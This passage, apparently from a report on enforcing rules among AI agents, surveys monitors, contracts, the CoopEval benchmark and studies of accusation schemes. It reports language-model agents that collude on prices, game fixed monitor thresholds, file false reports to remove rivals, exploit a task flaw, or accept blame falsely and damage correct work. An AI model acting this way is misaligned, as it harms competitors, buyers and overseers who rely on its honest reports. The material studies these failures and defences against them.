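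Two problems weaken the result somewhat. First, the collusion grades use market shares and specialisation, which the Oracle also monitors, so a firm that learned to stay below the Oracle's thresholds would get a better grade even if buyers paid no less. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues say that fixed thresholds may invite such gaming. Second, the governance graph gave firms regular feedback on their conduct and the written ban did not, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the feedback from that of the fines.

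### Who controls the monitor

In the experiment, the researchers wrote the rules, ran the market, saw every firm's output and deducted the fines. Outside the experiment, someone would have to grant each of those powers to the software's operator.

Publishing the rules limits what the operator can do with them. The software computes a digest of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text, so firms can check that the rules in force are the ones they were shown. The Controller can impose only the sanctions listed, and outsiders can use the log to check its decisions. But firms cannot use these safeguards to check whether the thresholds were fair or the output figures were true. Proof of misconduct helps them only if someone can overrule the operator or they can move to another market.

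Enforcers may also lack a full view of the market, since two firms might sell through different platforms that each see only part of it. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues note that agents in different systems may have no institution that they all trust, and that privacy law can prevent anyone from keeping a complete central log. Automatic enforcement removes the need to motivate a punisher, but only for someone who can already access the records and control the sanction.

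### Mediators and contracts

Agents can also change their own incentives before they act, instead of waiting for a violation. Suppose the earlier exchange of services between two agents happens only once. Each earns 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 3 and the other earns 0.

A mediator is a third party, possibly a program, that acts for any agent that delegates its decision to it. Its plan is public. If both agents delegate, it cooperates for both, and if only one does, it defects for that one. An agent whose partner delegates earns 2 by delegating too, and at most 1 by acting alone. If the partner acts alone, delegating earns the same as defecting. Delegating is therefore never worse than acting alone, and nobody needs to punish anyone afterwards.

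In larger groups, this plan gives every agent a veto. If nine of the ten agents with the common pot delegate and one stays out, the mediator has to withhold all nine contributions, leaving those agents with 10 units each instead of 30. If it contributed for them anyway, the holdout would earn 37, so every agent would earn more by being the holdout.

A contract leaves the decision with the agents but changes what they earn from it. Suppose both sign an agreement that an agent that defects on a cooperator must pay it 1.5 units:

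| Agent's choice | Earnings if partner cooperates | Earnings if partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, no contract | 2 | 0 |
| Defect, no contract | 3 | 1 |
| Cooperate, with contract | 2 | 1.5 |
| Defect, with contract | 1.5 | 1 |

Whatever its partner does, an agent earns 1 more by defecting if there is no contract, and 0.5 more by cooperating if there is one. Any transfer above 1 makes cooperating earn more than defecting. Unlike the fines in the laboratory games, a transfer destroys nothing, because the defector's loss goes to the agent it harmed.

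The calculation holds only if the defector pays. It already has its 3 units and would rather keep them, so somebody has to collect the 1.5. If collection succeeds with probability *p*, cooperating is better only when 1.5 × *p* is greater than 1, so collection must succeed more than two times in three. A court could collect from an operator it can identify and reach. A platform could take the money from the agent's account if the account holds enough.

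Software can also collect compensation from a defector if the agents pay a deposit in advance. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds money and pays it out under a preset rule. If each agent has locked up 1.5 units, the program can compensate the cooperator without the defector's consent. But the program can't determine whether a security audit was careful, so someone still has to report who defected, and whoever makes that report decides who gets the money.

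Another cryptographic commitment device fixes an agent's choice without revealing it. The agent publishes a digest of its choice combined with a random number, and later reveals both so that others can check them against the digest. The agent therefore can't change its choice after seeing what its partner does. The device doesn't make cooperation more profitable, because an agent can commit to defecting just as easily.

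### What six models did under four mechanisms

The most direct comparison of these arrangements comes from Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML. It uses four games:

- The *prisoner's dilemma* has the payoffs above.
- In the *traveller's dilemma*, two sellers choose prices from 2 to 5. Sellers with equal prices each earn that price. Otherwise the cheaper seller earns the lower price plus 2, and the other earns the lower price minus 2.
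- In the *trust game*, one player decides whether to entrust more money to another, who decides whether to share the proceeds. Each earns 10 if the first invests and the second shares, but the second can keep all 20.
- The *public goods game* has three players and a pot that grows by half.

The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. The prompts told each to maximise its own points. Tewolde and colleagues first had them play each game once with no mechanism, then tested four:

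- *Repetition* kept the same players together, with an 80 percent chance of another round.
- *Reputation* changed the partners every round and showed each player its partner's recent record. A fuller version also showed the records of that partner's earlier partners.
- *Mediation* and *contracts* worked as described above, except that the players proposed the terms themselves and chose one proposal by vote.

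On the scale below, 0 is what players earn if everyone defects and 1 is what they earn if everyone cooperates. The scores for single games are converted to this scale from the average payoffs that Tewolde and colleagues report:

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Public goods | Average | Average after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
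| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.23 | – |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost all the time. Contracts did best overall, and their advantage was largest in the public goods game, where retaliating against one player also hurts the other. Repetition did best in the trust game.

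The last column shows what might happen if users switched to the models that earn most. Tewolde and colleagues started with equal numbers of each model and then increased the share of the higher earners over 1,000 steps. With no mechanism, this removed the more cooperative models. Under repetition, mediation or contracts, it removed models that defected or handled the mechanism badly, and cooperation became nearly complete. The method doesn't work for reputation, where partners keep changing.

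This is encouraging, but selection could choose only among six general-purpose models. An operator might build an agent to exploit the others, a case Tewolde and colleagues leave to future work. They also prove that full cooperation can be a stable outcome under all these mechanisms, given a high enough chance of further rounds and, for reputation, the fuller record. Universal defection remains stable too, so the mechanisms don't guarantee cooperation.

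The weak results for reputation are surprising, because many agent marketplaces rely on it. The fuller record lowered the score from 0.32 to 0.23, although in theory it should help, since it lets an agent distinguish a justified refusal from cheating, as Sugden's rule requires. The models even cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no record. However, they had to interpret a raw history themselves. A system that works out each agent's standing and displays it as a simple label might do much better, but Tewolde and colleagues did not test one.

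Contracts worked partly because one good proposal was enough. In the public goods game, 94 percent of the proposed contracts would have made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the other players did. Mediation worked less well because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate even when it was in their interest.

Contracts also produced unequal results across models, which the average does not show. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while GPT-4o scored 0.45. In the public goods game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have had if everyone had defected, though its results varied widely between repetitions. A weaker agent can sign a contract that leaves it worse off, and its operator or clients bear the loss.

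The benchmark's own software carried out every contract and every mediator's plan without fail and at no charge, so the scores for contracts and mediation show how agents behave when reliable enforcement already exists. Repetition needed no such enforcement, so its score of 0.59 is more relevant to agents without a common authority.

### How much central authority returns

Contracts reintroduce less central authority than the other arrangements that depend on a third party. The collector has power only over agents that signed, and if they put down a deposit, it can take no more than that. A cheat can refuse to sign, but honest agents can then refuse to deal with the cheat. Agents have to trust a mediator more, because it makes their decisions for them, although they can still decline to delegate.

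Funds and hired enforcers can impose costs on agents that never agreed to them. *Voluntary rewards mediate the evolution of pool punishment* acknowledges that the theory of pool punishment assumes a central authority that, once established, has exclusive control over the incentives. The theory is therefore weak evidence for enforcement without such an authority. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's enforcer is easier to restrain because its income depends on the members' continued cooperation, but only if they can coordinate to withdraw it.

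The governance graph requires the most authority. Its operator must see every firm's output and be able to take a round's entire profit or stop a firm from producing. Public rules make this power more predictable but don't reduce it. The graph suits a platform whose owner already has such control, but would be a poor choice for a market that spans several platforms, where someone would first have to create that control.

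Agents with no common authority can sensibly rely on repeated dealings where partners meet often, and add contracts backed by deposits where they don't. Both are easiest to use when a program can check what each agent did. If a buyer says an audit was worthless and the seller says it was sound, someone has to decide which of them to believe before the deposit can be paid out.

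## Deciding who is guilty when reports may be false

Suppose a marketplace has 100 agents and 10 of them break its rules. Its test for misconduct catches 90 percent of violators and wrongly flags 10 percent of the other agents. The test therefore flags nine guilty agents and nine innocent ones.

The proportion depends on how common violations are. If 50 of the 100 agents broke the rules, the same test would accuse 45 guilty agents and 5 innocent ones. If only one did, it would accuse about ten innocent agents and usually the guilty one. A scheme that deters well therefore makes its accusations less reliable, because violators become rare while the test keeps flagging honest agents at the same rate.

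A scheme can satisfy the deterrence condition and still have this problem. When the fine falls on 90 percent of defectors and 10 percent of cooperators, a fine of only 9 is enough to deter an agent from defecting for a gain of 7, even if half of the agents fined are innocent.

If a single flag means removal, repeated testing removes more and more honest agents. A test that wrongly flags about 10 percent of them each round, with independent errors, would remove 79 percent after 15 rounds. Even a test that wrongly flags only 1 percent per round would remove 14 percent.

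### Agents that accuse their competitors

These errors are accidental, but an agent may also falsely accuse a rival on purpose. Ye and Steinhardt studied this in the social media market and the fishery described earlier, and in a simulated market for chatbots. Each run lasted up to 15 rounds. The social media market had 16 to 64 agents and 64 simulated voters. In the fishery, each agent could take up to 100 fish per round. In the chatbot market, pairs of agents answered the same request, and five simulated users chose between the two answers.

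The rules came from Meta's advertising standards, OpenAI's usage policies and a United Nations code of conduct for fisheries. Agents could report one another for breaking these rules, and an agent stopped earning once the platform removed it.

Half of the agents in every run were good and half were bad. Ye and Steinhardt produced the bad agents by further training (fine-tuning) a language model on examples of bad advice and insecure code, which are unrelated to advertising or fishing. The good agents got the same amount of extra training on sound advice and secure code. In other runs, they used prompts to make agents bad. The mildest prompt was an instruction to win at all costs, and the most explicit was an instruction to get rivals removed through reports.

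Under the simplest scheme, in which any report removes its target, the fine-tuned bad agents broke more rules than the good ones, and in the social media and chatbot markets a much larger share of their reports was false. Nobody had trained or told them to misuse reports. Some wrote in their reasoning that they were reporting an agent because its product competed with theirs. The platform removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones.

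In the fishery, the same kind of agent reported mostly accurately. A fisher loses most to the agents that overfish, so even a selfish one has good reason to report the real offenders, whereas an advertiser gains from the removal of any rival, honest or not. This suggests giving more weight to accusers that the alleged offence would have harmed, and less to those that would gain from the removal of an innocent agent.

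Despite their shared interests, the prompted agents told only to win at all costs filed so many false reports in the fishery that most agents were gone within three rounds.

Ye and Steinhardt may have overcounted false reports. They treated a report as false if their judge, GPT-5 mini, had not flagged the accused agent. GPT-5 mini missed 20 to 24 percent of the violators that a stronger judge flagged, so some of those reports were probably true. The chatbot prompt also asked every agent to consider its place on the leaderboard and whether to report its last opponent, which may have suggested that the two were connected. But the good agents received the same prompt and filed few false reports.

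Some agents do report real cheating. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes a DeepMind experiment in which a group of agents working on mathematical problems discovered an exploit. About 24 percent of them refused to use it and took other actions, such as warning others about cheating peers or filing bug reports. A platform would lose this information if it ignored all reports, so it needs a way to tell reliable accusers from unreliable ones.

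### Five ways to handle a report

Ye and Steinhardt compared five schemes. The simplest, described above, is called Naive.

Checked adds a verifier, a small language model that reads the accused agent's last three rounds of public actions and the accuser's stated reason. The platform removes the accused only if the verifier finds a clear violation. An accuser faces no penalty when the verifier rejects its report, so it can try again in the next round, and the platform must run another check for each attempt.

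Backfire removes the accuser if the verifier rejects its report. This discourages lying, but it punishes honest mistakes just as harshly and also removes accusers whose true reports the verifier wrongly rejects. If the verifier wrongly rejects one true report in ten, an agent that files a true report every round has a 79 percent chance of being removed within 15 rounds. An agent that never reports anyone avoids this risk, so Backfire gives agents another reason to leave enforcement to others.

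RepVote gives each accuser a reliability score instead. If the verifier has confirmed *v* of its reports and rejected *f*, the score is

(2 + v) / (3 + v + f)

A newcomer starts with a score of 2/3. Each report adds the accuser's score to a suspicion total for the accused, and the verifier examines the accused when that total reaches 2/3, so a single report from a newcomer triggers a check. After one false report, the accuser's score drops to 2/4, or 1/2, and its next report can't trigger a check without other reports against the same agent.

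An accuser can get around this by mixing true and false reports. Two confirmed reports make up for one false one, since (2 + 2)/(3 + 2 + 1) is again 2/3. An agent could lie in a third of its reports forever and still trigger a check by itself.

If each false report counts three times, one false report lowers a newcomer's score to 2/(3 + 3), or 1/3, and the agent needs six confirmed reports to recover. It can still lie in one report out of seven.

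EscRepVote closes this gap with penalties that escalate. The first false report counts as 3, the second as 6, the third as 9, and so on:

(2 + v) / (3 + v + 3 × (1 + 2 + … + f))

One false report again lowers a newcomer's score to 1/3, but further ones do much more damage. For an accuser that lies in half of its reports, the scores develop as follows:

| Reports filed | Equal weighting (RepVote) | False reports count three times | Escalating penalties (EscRepVote) |
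|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.01 |

The score levels off under fixed weights but keeps falling under escalating penalties, because the total penalty grows roughly with the square of the number of false reports, while the credit for true reports grows in proportion to their number. An accuser with *f* false reports needs 3*f*(*f* + 1) confirmed ones to keep its score at 2/3, or 6 for one false report and 330 for ten. For an accuser that files 300 reports to stay at or above 2/3, at most 100 can be false under equal weighting, 42 if each false report counts three times, and 9 under escalating penalties.

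The same arithmetic eventually discredits honest accusers too. An honest agent that is wrong in one report out of ten still has a score of 2/3 after 20 reports, but its score falls to 0.60 after 30 and to 0.06 after 1,000. This is unlikely to matter much in a simulation of 15 rounds, but a permanent marketplace would eventually ignore the honest agents that report most often. It could let old false reports expire, although this would also let liars regularly make new ones without being ignored.

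An agent with a score of 1/3 could also return to 2/3 by registering under a new name, so scoring accusers requires the same limits on new identities as shunning does. These simulations used fixed populations, so they don't show how well the scores would work if agents could re-register.

### How the schemes performed

For each round, Ye and Steinhardt recorded what share of the violators and what share of the compliant agents the platform had removed. They condensed these figures into a score that equals 1 if a scheme does no better than removing agents at random, and is higher if it removes mostly violators. Three settings and four kinds of bad agent (one fine-tuned and three prompted) gave 12 comparisons:

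| Scheme | Lowest score | Highest score | Times first or second, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.74 | 3.14 | 0 |
| Checked | 0.92 | 5.07 | 3 |
| Backfire | 0.72 | 6.83 | 6 |
| RepVote | 1.25 | 7.65 | 4 |
| EscRepVote | 1.77 | 4.47 | 11 |

EscRepVote was the most consistent scheme, although others scored higher in some settings. It also used less of the verifier's time than Checked in 8 of the 12 comparisons, because the platform doesn't check every report from an unreliable accuser.

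Backfire was the least predictable. It came first in five of the six comparisons where prompts encouraged false reports, because agents that lie constantly soon get themselves removed. But it also had the lowest score of all, doing worse than random removal with fine-tuned agents in the chatbot market. The highest score, 7.65, went to RepVote in the fishery with fine-tuned agents, whose reports were mostly accurate anyway. Ye and Steinhardt favour EscRepVote for a designer who doesn't know what kind of bad agents to expect.

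Small differences between the scores mean little. EscRepVote averaged 2.76 over Ye and Steinhardt's eight runs against fine-tuned agents in the social media market, but it scored 3.40 in a separate four-run test of the same setting.

The even split between good and bad agents also makes the schemes look more accurate than they might be in a market with fewer bad agents. Suppose a scheme removes 60 percent of violators and 20 percent of compliant agents. Among 100 agents split evenly, it removes 30 guilty agents and 10 innocent ones. If only 10 of the 100 are violators, it removes 6 guilty agents and 18 innocent ones, whose clients also lose their service. Fewer bad agents would probably make fewer false reports, so the scheme would remove fewer innocent ones, but nobody has tested how many fewer.

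The most important limit is that the platform still supplies the verifier, reads every agent's public actions and carries out the removals. The agents only notice violations. The experiment shows how a platform can use unreliable witnesses, but it offers much less help to a market without such a platform.

Even the reliability scores depend on the verifier, because a "confirmed" report is one the verifier agreed with. If the verifier regularly misses a certain kind of deception, agents that report it will lose standing. The verifier also reads the accuser's stated reason, which an accuser might learn to word persuasively. Ye and Steinhardt acknowledge that a sophisticated agent could target the verifier directly, but they did not test this.

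### Judges drawn from the group

Without a platform, the agents could judge one another. *Incentivising Monitoring in Open Normative Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to do this in communities such as Wikipedia, where members may honestly disagree about whether a contribution breaks the rules. A small, randomly chosen committee votes on each contribution.

Committees can reduce error. If each judge is independently wrong one time in ten, a majority vote of three judges is wrong 2.8 percent of the time, and a majority vote of five is wrong 0.9 percent of the time. In the marketplace with 10 violators among 100 agents, five such judges would catch nearly all the violators and convict fewer than one innocent agent on average.

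But AI judges may not err independently. If all five run on the same language model, they may make the same mistakes, and the committee could be little better than a single judge. Some judges may also be hostile. If half of the possible judges always vote to convict a rival, a randomly chosen committee of any odd size will convict an innocent rival at least half the time. If only 10 percent are hostile and the rest never err, a committee of five will do so less than 1 percent of the time.

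The judges also need a reason to examine the evidence when nobody knows the right answer to check their verdicts against. Alechina and colleagues use peer prediction, which rewards judges according to how well their verdicts match those of other judges. The rewards are tokens that members need in order to post, since a member could escape an ordinary fine by leaving and rejoining under a new identity.

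A judge loses one token if it disagrees with the majority, earns a reward if it joins the majority in finding a violation, and earns nothing if it joins the majority in finding none. If a tenth of the contributions are bad, the reward is slightly under nine tokens. A lazy judge that always votes to convict then earns almost nine tokens in one case out of ten and loses one token in each of the other nine, so it loses slightly on average. One that always votes to acquit never earns a reward and loses a token whenever the majority finds a violation. A careful judge that rarely errs earns about 0.9 tokens per case.

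However, the payments reward judges for agreeing with one another, even when they are wrong. If every judge approves everything without looking, no single judge gains by checking. Alechina and colleagues expect honest judging to prevail because most members want the standards upheld. That is plausible for an encyclopedia, but less so for a market in which every judge competes with the accused.

### Evidence from records and confessions

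A group could also rely less on accusations by keeping better records. Alqithami (2025), in *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (multi-agent systems), proposes a log of agents' interactions that nobody can alter unnoticed. Statistical tests check for sudden changes in the group's behaviour, and a second program estimates which agents caused them.

In simulations where 10 percent of the agents were hostile, this program ranked the right agent as most responsible 97 percent of the time on average. The median detection delay in the adversarial runs was 71 steps, and in a quarter of cases it was more than 177. Across all the conditions tested, the whole system, including its corrective measures, reduced the share of harmful interactions by a median of only 12 percent.

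This method works best for rules that a program can check, such as a limit on how much of a resource each agent may take. A log can prove that an agent published an advertisement, but not that the advertisement was deceptive. The method also doesn't rule out false accusations entirely. Alqithami's threat model includes hostile agents that work together to set off false alarms, or that stay just below the level that triggers an alarm.

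Language models often accept blame for things they did not do, so an accused agent's confession is unreliable evidence of guilt. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, gave 14 models tasks in which an agent's work was verifiably correct, then blamed that work for a later problem. The agent could find evidence that supported its work, but not the facts that would have settled the matter. The proper response was to leave the work unchanged and ask for the missing evidence.

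When Mao and colleagues accused models of faulty work, Claude Sonnet 5 accepted at least part of the blame in 3.5 percent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 41 percent, and the small model Qwen-3.5-9B in 69 percent. Suppose the marketplace accuses all 100 of its agents and the 10 guilty ones confess. If the 90 innocent agents confess as often as GPT-5.6 Sol did, about 37 of them will confess too, and only about one confession in five will be true. At Claude Sonnet 5's rate, about three in four would be true. These marketplace estimates are only illustrative, because agents may respond differently when accused of breaking a rule.

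A false accusation can also do harm without a verdict. Many accused agents damaged their own work while trying to correct the supposed fault, in up to 60 percent of runs for the worst model. A dishonest rival could therefore hurt a competitor by complaining to it. Mao and colleagues gave agents a written rule to present new evidence that others could check before undoing any verified work. In two of the models, this cut the rate of accepting blame from 39 to 17 percent.

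### Error, protest and sabotage

Even when it is certain that an agent broke a rule, a sanction may be the wrong response. Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, argue that an institution should first establish why the agent broke the rule. They distinguish unintentional violations from four kinds of deliberate disobedience:

| Kind of violation | Example | Response |
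|---|---|---|
| Unintentional | An agent did not know that the rule existed | Usually a milder response, and a clearer rule |
| Direct disobedience | A driverless taxi speeds on an empty road to save time | Sanction, and a review of the monitoring |
| Justified exception | The taxi speeds because its passenger needs urgent medical care | Record the violation but waive the sanction |
| Civil disobedience | Activists openly post banned images that teach breast self-examination | Sanction, and a review of the rule |
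| Trolling | A car always speeds because its owner wants to show that fines don't matter | Sanction, and no say in changing the rule |

The distinction matters for the booking agents described earlier. An agent that reserves three slots for a patient may be trying to get the most convenient time, may have repeated its request because the clinic's server didn't respond, or may be holding extra slots because the patient's operation could move at short notice. A ban would deter the first agent, but it wouldn't prevent the server fault, and it would discourage agents from helping patients whose operations might move.

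Slavkovik and colleagues would classify a violation by the reasons the agent gives, whether it acted openly, and whether it accepts the sanction. If the evidence does not support the agent's excuse or justification, they would treat the case as direct disobedience. This default makes invented excuses less useful, but it puts the burden of proof on the accused. An agent that accepts blame too readily would offer no defence and receive the full sanction.

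Language models can produce a plausible reason for almost anything, so a judge should give little weight to how convincing an explanation sounds. A server log showing that a request failed is much better evidence. Openness about a violation is also weak evidence, because an operator can instruct its agent to announce every violation as a protest.

Slavkovik and colleagues make a conceptual argument and did not test it on agents. They assume one set of rules and an institution that never makes mistakes, and they leave the right to contest a decision to later work. A fallible judge has more ways to be wrong when it must choose among five kinds of violation than when it only decides whether the agent broke the rule. When the motive is uncertain, a small sanction that the judge can later reverse is safer than removing the agent.

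## How sanctions reach people who broke no rule

The clinics in the earlier example were right that the agent had broken a rule, but when they stopped accepting its bookings, 100 patients were left without a way to get appointments. More accurate verdicts would not have helped these patients, because the ban itself harmed them through their dealings with the agent.

### How the harm travels

Clients of a sanctioned agent suffer the most direct losses, and they lose more the longer it takes to replace the agent. A client can easily replace an agent that only looks up train times, but may need weeks to replace one that holds their passwords, medical history and half-finished insurance claim.

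Agents also depend on one another, so a sanction can hurt people who never chose the offender. Suppose five booking agents, each with 100 patients, rely on the same translation agent to deal with clinics abroad. If a platform removes the translation agent for faking reviews, 500 patients may miss out on appointments, and most of them will never have heard of that agent.

An operator may try to recover a fine from its clients. In theory, the operator should bear most of a single unexpected fine itself, because if it already charges the most profitable price, raising that price would reduce its profit. But an operator that expects to pay 1 unit in fines for every 20 bookings will treat the fines as a running cost of 0.05 per booking and pass some of that cost on to clients, especially if its competitors face the same fines. It may also cut spending on customer support, or on the checks that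 would have prevented the next violation.

Sometimes the operator has done nothing wrong in the ordinary sense. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, point out that collusion between agents is hard to trace to particular parts of a model or its training. A sanction may therefore penalise a firm for behaviour it never programmed. They also warn that if a platform punishes coordination too harshly, agents may avoid legitimate cooperation as well. This harms everyone who would have benefited from that cooperation.

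Where agents can punish only by withholding cooperation from the whole group, most of the damage falls on agents who broke no rule. If the nine contributors in the ten-agent example respond to a single defector by withholding in the next round, every agent ends that round with 10 units. The defector earns 27 units less than in the round before, and the nine contributors earn 17 less each. Their combined loss of 153 units is 85 percent of the total. Kandori's contagious punishment harms innocent agents in much the same way.

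If agents in a fishery retaliate by overfishing, the damage lasts longer, because their dispute this year leaves fewer fish for people who want them next year.

### Punishment that keeps prices high

Punishment can also hurt outsiders when it works as the group intends. In a price cartel, for example, the threat of a price war keeps sellers from undercutting one another, so buyers pay more.

According to Idowu and colleagues, collusion is easier when a few parties deal with one another repeatedly and can observe each other's behaviour. It lasts only if they can also detect cheating and credibly punish it. Largely the same conditions help honest agents enforce a good rule. Public records can help a cartel too. The European Commission found that container shipping companies were signalling future price rises through public announcements. It made them stop publishing such intentions but did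 not fine them.

Programs can learn this kind of punishment without anyone telling them to. In 2020, the economist Emilio Calvano and three colleagues reported simulations of pricing programs that learned by trial and error. The programs couldn't communicate and had no instructions to collude, but they settled on prices above the competitive level. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, its rival responded by cutting its own, and both then gradually returned to the high price. The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, so it was unclear whether this would happen in a real market.

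Language models don't need such long training. In 2024, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer found that pricing agents built on language models quickly reached prices above the competitive level, partly because of concern about price wars. Small changes in the wording of the prompt had a large effect on prices. Newer models also colluded often in the governance-graph study when no rules applied.

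The threat of a price war harms buyers when it stops sellers from undercutting each other, although an actual war would benefit them. Suppose two sellers together sell 1,000 units a day at 12 per unit, when competition would bring the price down to 10. Buyers overpay by 2,000 a day. If one seller undercuts the other and a price war drives the price to 9, buyers save 3,000 a day compared with the cartel price for as long as the war lasts. If the threat works perfectly, the war never happens, and someone who measured only the sellers' behaviour would see full cooperation and no punishment while buyers kept overpaying.

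An outside sanction can break up such collusion. Idowu and colleagues describe a 2024 simulation by Chica and colleagues in which competing platforms reliably learned to collude. Adding a penalty for prices above the market average sharply reduced collusion, and a large penalty nearly eliminated it. However, the researchers built the penalty into the platforms' learning formula, and a real market authority would rarely have that kind of access to a seller's agent.

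### When an exclusion does more harm than the violation

Suppose an agent hoards clinic appointments, and 10,000 people each lose one minute a day as a result, or 10,000 minutes in total. If the agent is excluded for a day, its 1,000 clients have to phone the clinics themselves and lose 30 minutes each, or 30,000 minutes in total. The exclusion therefore saves time only if it prevents more than three days of hoarding.

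The agent can't hoard appointments while it is excluded, so the ban itself prevents one of those days. The rest will be prevented only if the agent behaves better afterwards or other agents see the ban and decide not to hoard. If nine similar agents each refrain for a single day, they save 90,000 minutes, three times the number lost through the exclusion. If no other agent learns of the ban, all of its benefit has to come from the punished agent.

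A longer ban doesn't help by itself, because the clients lose 30,000 minutes for each extra day and everyone else saves only 10,000. But if all the clients have switched to another service after two days, they lose only 60,000 minutes even under a permanent ban, and everyone else saves that much once the ban has prevented six days of violation. The operator must not be able to return under a new name, however, or the clients will have lost their service for nothing.

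Some exclusions will hit agents that did nothing wrong. These cost clients just as much but prevent no violations, so the justified exclusions have to make up for them. Call the harm from a day's exclusion *H*, the harm from a day's violation *V*, and the share of exclusions that are wrongful *w*. The number of days of violation that each justified exclusion must prevent is then more than

H / (V × (1 − w))

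In this example, *H*/*V* is 3:

| Share of exclusions that are wrongful | Days of violation each justified exclusion must prevent |
|---|---|
| None | more than 3 |
| One in five | more than 3.75 |
| One in two | more than 6 |
| Three in four | more than 12 |

The last row may look extreme, but it matches the marketplace described earlier in which a scheme removed 6 violators and 18 compliant agents.

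The calculation's weakest assumption is that every minute matters equally. Ten thousand people may hardly notice an extra minute each, while a client who loses half an hour may miss an urgent appointment. Some people would also object to adding the two harms together, because they think deliberately imposing a loss on someone innocent needs a stronger justification than failing to prevent one. The calculation can't settle that objection, but it is still useful for rejecting sanctions that do more damage than the violation even on the assumptions most favourable to them.

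### How often sanctions between states succeed

States also lack a common authority that can reliably punish them, so they often respond to a violation by cutting off trade or finance. Researchers have studied the effects for decades, including those on people who had no part in the offending policy.

In *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (2007), Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues examined 174 sanctions cases between the First World War and 2000, which they counted as 204 attempts because some involved several targets or goals. They judged 34 percent of the attempts at least partly successful. The rate was 51 percent for modest goals, such as the release of a political prisoner, and between 21 and 31 percent for more ambitious ones.

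The political scientist Robert Pape had already disputed such figures in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), which re-examined an earlier edition of the same research. That edition counted 40 successes in 115 cases, and Pape accepted only 5 of the 40. He concluded that military force had settled 18 others. In 8 he found no evidence that the target had given in, 6 were not economic sanctions by his definition, and the remaining 3 were unclear. After he removed cases he thought didn't belong in the data, the success rate was 6 percent.

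The two sides are partly answering different questions. Hufbauer and colleagues count sanctions as a success if they contributed modestly to a goal the sender partly achieved, even if the sender also used force. Pape asks what sanctions can achieve alone. His question is more relevant to an agent platform, which usually has no stronger measure to use if sanctions fail.

The break-even point depends heavily on the success rate. If one justified exclusion in three changes an agent's behaviour, the successful one has to prevent about nine days of violation to offset all three. At Pape's rate of 6 percent, it would have to prevent about 50. But both rates measure whether a government gave in, and a scheme for AI agents should mainly discourage other agents from breaking the rule. A sanction can still deter others when it fails against its target. Hufbauer and colleagues cite a 2007 statistical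 study which found that sanctions against one party to a military conflict modestly deterred similar countries from starting new conflicts over the next five years.

Greater hardship doesn't reliably bring success either. Pape found no statistically significant link between the target's losses and its willingness to give in, and noted that Iraq had lost 48 percent of its national income without yielding. In Hufbauer and colleagues' data, sanctions cost the target an average of 3.3 percent of its national income when they succeeded and 1.6 percent when they failed, but these averages exclude Iraq as an extreme case.

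He says this happens partly because rulers can make others bear the losses. When Britain and the United Nations imposed sanctions on white-ruled Rhodesia, white people's living standards rose while incomes fell for black people, who had the least influence over the policy the sanctions were meant to change.

### The deaths that researchers attribute to sanctions

*Effects of international sanctions on age-specific mortality* (Rodríguez, Rendón and Weisbrot, 2025, in *The Lancet Global Health*) gives the most ambitious estimate of the harm, based on 152 countries between 1971 and 2021. It estimates that sanctions imposed by the United States or the European Union without the United Nations caused about 564,000 deaths a year between 2012 and 2021 (95 percent confidence interval about 368,000 to 761,000). That is 3.6 percent of all deaths in the sanctioned countries, and similar to some estimates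 of the yearly death toll from war.

Mortality rose most among young children, by about 9 percent for those under five, compared with about 2 percent for people aged 60 to 80. Sanctions on a country can reduce the public revenue that pays for health care and the foreign currency that pays for imported food and medicine. They can also make it harder for aid organisations to operate. The effects generally grew the longer the sanctions lasted.

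Showing that sanctions caused these deaths is difficult because governments tend to sanction countries that are already in trouble. Rodríguez and colleagues gave more weight to unsanctioned countries that resembled the sanctioned ones, and checked that mortality had not begun to rise before the sanctions did. They also used countries' votes at the United Nations to predict which would face sanctions, assuming that a country's foreign policy doesn't otherwise affect its people's health. This last test gave significant results mainly for infants and young children, so the evidence for working-age adults is weaker.

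Rodríguez and colleagues found no significant effect of United Nations sanctions on mortality, but they warn that a substantial effect remains possible. *Life expectancy is a late signal of sanctions-related harm* (Majdzadeh, 2026) reports that an earlier study by Gutmann and colleagues linked United Nations sanctions to a loss of 1.2 to 1.4 years of life expectancy. A sanction may therefore be harmful even if many parties agreed to it.

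Majdzadeh also raises a difficulty for the mortality estimates. Iran has faced some of the longest and most extensive sanctions in the world, but its life expectancy shows no clear break when the sanctions changed. He doesn't conclude that the sanctions were harmless. A 20-year study of Iran that he co-wrote found repeated pressure on the supply and price of medicines and on the continuity of treatment. Another channel he lists is overcompliance, in which banks and suppliers refuse lawful business because they fear breaking the rules. Damage of this kind may appear years before it affects national death rates, and it may never affect them.

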